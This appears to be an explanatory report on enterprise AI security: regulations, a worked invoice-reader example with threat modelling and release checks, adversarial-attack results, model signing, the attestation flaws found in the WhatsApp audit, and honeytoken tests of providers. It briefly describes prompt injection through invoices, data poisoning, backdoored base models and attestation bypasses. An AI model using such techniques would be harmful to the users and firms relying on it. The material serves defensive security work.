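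From 2022, US federal agencies had to get software suppliers to sign a statement that they followed practices from NIST's framework. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the rule, arguing that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. This criticism is plausible, because careless suppliers can sign a form as easily as careful ones, but the office did not base its decision on an experiment.

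One argument for binding rules is that people often skip security measures that are voluntary. Most of the 25 AI projects that Ada Logics reviewed ran no security static analysis, although good tools are free. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which certifies that an organisation has five basic protections, offers some evidence that required measures help. The British government reports that organisations with these protections make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. Much of that difference could be due to selection, as in comparisons of audited and unaudited projects. The scheme covers basics such as updates and access control, so it provides little evidence about measures against prompt injection.

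A rule's effect on security probably depends on whether a product can visibly fail it. A company could satisfy ETSI's requirement for a security assessment with a report on 100 old attacks that its developers had already trained the model to resist. The Cyber Resilience Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is harder to satisfy with a report alone, because an outsider can compare the product's components with the CVE catalogue. That comparison would reveal a version of llama.cpp with a published flaw, though not a flaw that is still unknown.

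Some documents also help directly with security. ETSI requires developers to record where they obtained public training data, and recommends noting the web address and the date. If researchers discover that someone poisoned a website in March, a developer with such a record can quickly check whether the model was trained on the poisoned data.

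## How do enterprises put these practices to work?

Standards and laws leave most of the method to the enterprise, which has to decide who does the work and what happens when a check fails. It also has to establish which code it can read, which depends on whether it trains its own models, builds on another company's model, or buys a finished product.

### Three positions

| Position | Code it can audit | What it can only test from outside | What it must obtain by contract |
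|---|---|---|---|
| Trains its own models | Data pipeline, training code, inference server, application | The weights, and the chips and firmware of other makers | Origin of bought data; warnings and updates from hardware and cloud suppliers |
| Builds on another company's model | Fine-tuning code, application, tools, any open-source inference server | The model, and the provider's servers if it rents the model | Notice before the model changes; limits on keeping prompts; reports of incidents |
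| Buys a finished product | Its own settings, and code that connects the product to other systems | The whole product | Recent audit reports, a list of components, deadlines for fixes, permission to test |

A company can hold several positions at once. The company with the staff assistant builds on another organisation's model, but it may also buy payroll software that already includes an AI feature.

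Even a company that trains its own models depends on suppliers. Meta, for example, runs WhatsApp's AI features on protected hardware from AMD and Nvidia so that Meta cannot read users' messages. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the system checked whether AMD's firmware had the latest security patches, but it relied on the patch level the firmware itself reported. An attacker who had compromised an old version could have made it report a newer patch level. Meta now compares the reported level with an AMD-signed certificate.

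A buyer needs permission to test because an unannounced attack on a shared service could break the law and disrupt other customers. The buyer can seldom read the supplier's source code, so it has to rely on someone else's audit. It should ask which version the auditors examined, what they left out, and which findings remain open.

Some suppliers may open more of their code. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that the AI company Cohere plans to publish the software behind its Model Vault service. Independent auditors could then check whether the software logs, exports or leaks customers' data.

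### An invoice reader, from proposal to release

Suppose the finance department wants the staff assistant to read suppliers' invoices. The new tool would extract the supplier, amount and order number from each PDF, compare them with the company's purchase orders, and prepare a payment for a clerk to approve.

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework with eight roles for building security into machine-learning operations. The roles could apply to the invoice reader as follows.

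| Role | Task for the invoice reader |
|---|---|
| Business stakeholder | The head of finance states what the tool is for and which losses are unacceptable |
| Solution architect | Updates the threat model and chooses the design |
| Data scientist | Tests how the model handles honest and hostile invoices |
| Data engineer | Prepares invented invoices for testing |
| Software engineer | Writes the tool and its unit tests |
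| DevOps engineer | Builds the automatic checks into the release process |
| MLOps engineer | Coordinates the previous four and puts the tool into use |
| SecMLOps engineer | Leads security testing, monitoring and the response to incidents |

A smaller company may have three people for these eight roles. That can work, provided that nobody approves their own code.

The architect updates the **threat model** with the SecMLOps engineer and a clerk who knows how invoice fraud works, before anyone writes code. Invoices come from outside, so the team adds a trust boundary to the diagram where their text enters the prompt. It adds another where the model's output becomes a payment, and adds the register of suppliers' bank accounts to the list of assets. An attacker could send a false invoice with a new account number, hide instructions to the model in the PDF, or send a malformed file that exploits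 the PDF reader.

To counter the first threat, the group requires the tool to take account numbers only from the supplier register, never from the invoice or the model's output. The test for this replaces the model with a stub that returns a different account number with every invoice, and it fails if any prepared payment contains that number. To guard against the malformed file, the architect has the PDF reader run in an isolated process without passwords or network access.

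**Checks that block release.** The DevOps engineer sets up the release process so that it stops if any of these checks fails.

| Check | Who answers for it | What blocks the release |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Architect and SecMLOps engineer | One of them has not approved the update |
| Security requirements | Software engineer | Any failed test |
| Code review | A developer who did not write the change | An open objection to code that handles payments or access rights |
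| Static analysis and dependency scan | Software engineer | A new high-severity alert that nobody has resolved |
| Fuzzing of the PDF reader | SecMLOps engineer | A crash that nobody has explained |
| Hostile invoices | Data scientist | A prepared payment that breaks a requirement |
| Inventory | MLOps engineer | A component with no recorded origin or version |

**Exceptions.** The dependency scan reports a high-severity vulnerability in the PDF library that has no fix. The vulnerability is in a feature for playing embedded video, which the tool has switched off. The developers want to release anyway, but they should not make that decision, because they are under pressure to deliver and would not bear the loss. If the vulnerability could harm only the finance department, the head of finance can accept the risk on the SecMLOps engineer's written advice. If it could expose other departments'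 systems, someone responsible for all the affected departments should decide.

The exception could last 30 days, with a written reason and a test confirming that the video feature stays off. The exact length is a matter of judgement, but the exception needs an end date, and the tool should switch off automatically when that date passes, because people otherwise forget about the exception. The company could also rule out exceptions for certain requirements, such as the one on account numbers.

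Meta's handling of the WhatsApp audit is a good model for recording decisions about audit findings. It fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly resolved four. It deliberately left the other eight open, all low-severity or informational, and Trail of Bits published Meta's reason for each.

**Release.** Five clerks use the tool for two weeks before everyone else gets it. Zhang and colleagues also recommend releasing in stages and keeping the last verified version ready, in case the new one has to be withdrawn.

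**A later vulnerability.** Three months later, a supplier's employee writes to the security address on the company's website. She has noticed that the tool checks whether an order number exists and whether the amount matches, but not whether the order belongs to the supplier who sent the invoice. A dishonest supplier could therefore quote another firm's order and receive the payment into its own registered account. The company then takes these steps:

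1. The SecMLOps engineer confirms receipt and reproduces the fault on a test copy with two invented suppliers.
2. The MLOps engineer switches off payment preparation. Returning to an earlier version would not help, because every version has the fault.
3. Finance searches past payments for orders that belonged to somebody else, in case anyone has already exploited it.
4. The software engineer adds the missing check, and a test that fails on the old version.
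5. The SecMLOps engineer re-checks the fix, and the new version goes through the same release checks as the first.
6. The architect adds the dishonest supplier to the threat model, which had considered only outsiders pretending to be suppliers.
7. The company tells the reporter what it fixed and when.

If the fault had been in the PDF library, the company would have reported it privately to the maintainers and kept the tool switched off or isolated it further until a fix arrived. In some cases, it would also have had a legal duty to notify authorities or the people affected.

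### What the SecMLOps case study measured

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their framework with a system that detects pedestrians in street images, as a self-driving car might. They used a public dataset with 2,975 images for training and 500 for validation. Their defences included training the model on deliberately altered images and stopping training early.

They then attacked the system in several ways. One attack poisoned the training data by moving pedestrian labels onto objects such as trees. Two others, called FGSM and DeepFool, changed the input images slightly to mislead the trained model. The table gives the average miss rate, a measure of how many pedestrians the system overlooks, counting only those who were reasonably large and visible.

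| Attack | Miss rate without defences | Miss rate with defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| Poisoned labels and FGSM | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences clearly helped against these attacks, but they slightly raised the miss rate when nobody was attacking and increased the time to process an image from 39 to 47 milliseconds. The miss rate can rise more than the table shows. In a separate comparison of training runs, it was 11.3 percent with no defence, about 16 percent with a moderate one and about 24 percent with a stronger one.

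This is evidence for a set of training techniques, not for the eight roles, the approvals or the record-keeping, because one researcher could have applied the same techniques and got the same result. Zhang and colleagues also found that the defences used during training sometimes matched or outperformed the whole set. They warn that their settings would be wrong for other kinds of system, so the results are of little use for judging a language model that reads invoices.

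The study also shows that a company has to define its release checks precisely. Zhang and colleagues' policy requires a model under attack to keep at least 80 percent of its normal performance. With defences in place, the FGSM attack raised the miss rate from 11.4 to 14.9 percent. If performance means the share of pedestrians detected, the system kept about 96 percent of it and passes easily. But it also missed almost a third more pedestrians than before, which a safety engineer might well consider a failure.

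### Inventories and signatures

When a new CVE is published, a company has to know whether it uses the affected component. It can check a software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets, and two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for both.

For the invoice reader, the list would include the PDF library and its version, the inference server, the base model with its producer and fingerprint, the fine-tuning records with their date and source, and the version of the system prompt. If researchers find a backdoor in the base model, the company can then look up every system that uses that model.

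The WhatsApp audit shows why such a list is useful even to a very capable company. Trail of Bits' full report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), lists among its findings outdated versions of two encryption libraries with known CVEs. A current inventory, compared daily with the CVE catalogue, should reveal these without an auditor.

An inventory is only a statement by whoever compiled it. It may leave out copied code, and a supplier may not know what its own suppliers included. An entry can give a dataset's web address without showing that the data are trustworthy.

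Signing lets a company detect later changes to a model file. The producer's software computes a fingerprint of each file in the model, puts the fingerprints in a list, and signs the list with a secret key. Before loading the model, the company's server recomputes the fingerprints and checks the signature with the producer's public key. If anyone has changed a single byte, the check fails.

Trail of Bits found that some fingerprints in WhatsApp's system did not preserve the structure of the files they covered. In general, if a fingerprint covers the contents of several files but not their names and folders, an attacker may be able to rearrange the files unnoticed. An old signature also stays valid until it expires or somebody revokes it, so an attacker could replace a repaired model with an earlier signed version that still has the fault. Removing the old version from the company's list of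 approved fingerprints guards against this.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which components the maker lists | Whether the list is complete and true |
| Signed model file | The file has not changed since the key's owner signed it | How the owner trained it, and whether the server uses it |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a protected machine started | Anything the machine loads later without measuring it |
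| Proof of inference | A particular response came from a particular model | Whether that model is safe |

The last two rows matter mainly to companies that rent a model, because these companies never handle the model file. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a user cannot check which model produced a response. A service that relays requests could secretly substitute a cheaper model, and an attacker could alter the response in transit.

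With hardware attestation, a protected machine signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, and the customer's device checks the signed fingerprint before sending any data. WhatsApp uses this method, and the audit found ways to bypass it. The system loaded a configuration file after the hardware had taken the fingerprint, so a dishonest Meta employee could have used the file to load a malicious program that copied every message without changing the fingerprint. The signed statement also was not tied to a particular connection, so an attacker who broke into one machine once could have copied its statement and keys and used them indefinitely to run a false server. Meta fixed both faults.

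A proof of inference would not depend on the hardware in this way. The provider commits to one model and attaches to each response a mathematical proof that this model produced it. Anthropic and its academic partners have reported progress on such proofs for language models. The proofs would also be valid for a backdoored model, so the customer would still need to test the model's behaviour.

### Inside and outside auditors

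| | Internal auditors | Outside auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Answer to the same management as the developers | Have another employer, but the client pays and agrees the scope |
| Access | Continuous, with knowledge of the company's own rules | What the client provides, for a limited time |
| Cost | Salaries, spread over many reviews | A fee for each audit, plus staff time to answer questions |
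| Publication | Rare | Possible if the client agrees |

Internal auditors suit systems that change often, such as the invoice reader, because they know which employee may approve which payment and need no new contract for each review. Outside auditors are more useful when the architecture is new, when the company lacks the necessary skills, or when customers have to trust the result.

The effort for an outside audit varies widely. Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023) lists two weeks of work on the model file format, while Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 12 weeks on WhatsApp's system. The audit of Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on sensitive data from people's phones and is meant to keep that data private even from Google, took more work. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that ten consultants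 from the security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days on it, or about 20 working weeks. Fifteen of those days went into the public report, so publishing an audit adds noticeably to the work.

The public report also shows the strengths and limits of an independent audit. NCC Group gave Google its detailed findings privately and published a summary that included Google's response. The most notable findings were ways to overload parts of the system, a weakness in the connection protocol, and a timing attack that could reveal which user had sent a request. The auditors rated the first two as low risks and the timing attack as hard to exploit. Google said it was fixing the overload faults and argued that traffic from many users already makes the timing attack difficult.

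The auditors' main conclusion was that the design protects users well against dishonest employees, but not against Google itself if the whole organisation decided to read the data. This is because Google makes the chips, which have to process the data unencrypted. An internal auditor could have reached the same conclusion, but customers would probably never have seen it.

The scope excluded the phone apps and the underlying confidential computing platform, which uses AMD's technology. Several of the faults in WhatsApp's system were in how Meta used the same technology. The summary therefore does not show whether Google avoided those faults.

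Google commissioned another audit when the design changed. In 2025, the servers were designed to keep user data only in working memory and never store it. In September 2026, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, 2026) announced a memory that persists between sessions and follows users across devices. The system stores this data encrypted, with keys that exist only on the user's devices, and decrypts it briefly in a protected area of the server. The earlier audit report could not cover this memory, because one of the protections it described was that the servers stored nothing. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google published the results of an independent audit and a public record of its server software. Trail of Bits, rather than NCC Group, lists this audit among its work.

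### How common are these practices?

Reliable figures on how many enterprises work this way are hard to find. *Nearly all security bosses are worried about AI safety* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a third of security chiefs still rely on manual code review before launch. The survey appears to come from Salt Security, which sells security software and benefits if companies feel unprepared. The figure is also ambiguous, because a company that relies on manual review may have no other check, or may run automatic tools first and have a person review the results.

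Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts, who ranked the development of auditing protocols for AI companies and systems seventh in importance and permission frameworks for AI agents third. The ranking reflects expert opinion rather than adoption, and Irregular sells audits as well as red teaming. Gekker and colleagues do conclude, however, that companies and governments have not yet adopted systematic security practices for AI. If there is no agreed protocol, two companies that both say they audit their AI systems may be doing very different things, which would make even a good survey hard to interpret.

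Most of the 25 open-source projects in the Ada Logics review ran no security static analysis. Enterprises may do better because they have their own security staff and auditors, but many build on such projects.

### What gets in the way

Data scientists often work outside the security process. They may write experimental code on their own machines, download a model, and try it on real company data long before anyone plans a release. When the experiment succeeds, the company wants to use the result quickly, and the security team first sees it a week before launch. Zhang and colleagues address this by giving data scientists security duties and requiring both a data scientist and the SecMLOps engineer to approve each model version. They also require checks on every external model before anyone builds on it.

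Rules alone may not change habits if following them takes longer than ignoring them. A company could keep an internal store of models that it has checked and signed, and make it faster to use than the public sites. Data scientists would then have a reason to use the store even when nobody is monitoring them.

Review capacity is another limit, and AI has made it tighter. If a company makes 200 code changes a week and each takes 20 minutes to review, the reviews take about 67 hours, enough work for nearly two full-time reviewers. If people review only the 30 changes that affect payments, access rights or outside messages, the work takes ten hours. The company then depends on automatic checks for the other 170, and on somebody sorting the changes correctly. For example, a change to a shared date function might look harmless but extend every employee's access by a day.

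Some suppliers cannot be inspected at all. In *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a researcher says a lack of public documentation hindered their attempt to work out how Nvidia's protected hardware functions. A customer can ask for an audit report, but a supplier with many customers has little reason to negotiate with a small one.

A customer can still test how such a supplier treats its data. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts, sent them to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Someone did try, which revealed a breach or misuse. OpenRouter, which passes prompts on to many providers, disconnected three of them. According to Miller, one of the three was apparently a provider that runs models only on protected hardware.

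A company that rents a model could do the same with a password to an empty mail account. An attempt to log in would show that the password had leaked. It would not necessarily show where, because the prompt may pass through several firms. If nobody tries to log in, that is only weak evidence that the supplier is safe, because a thief may have overlooked the password or may be saving it for later.
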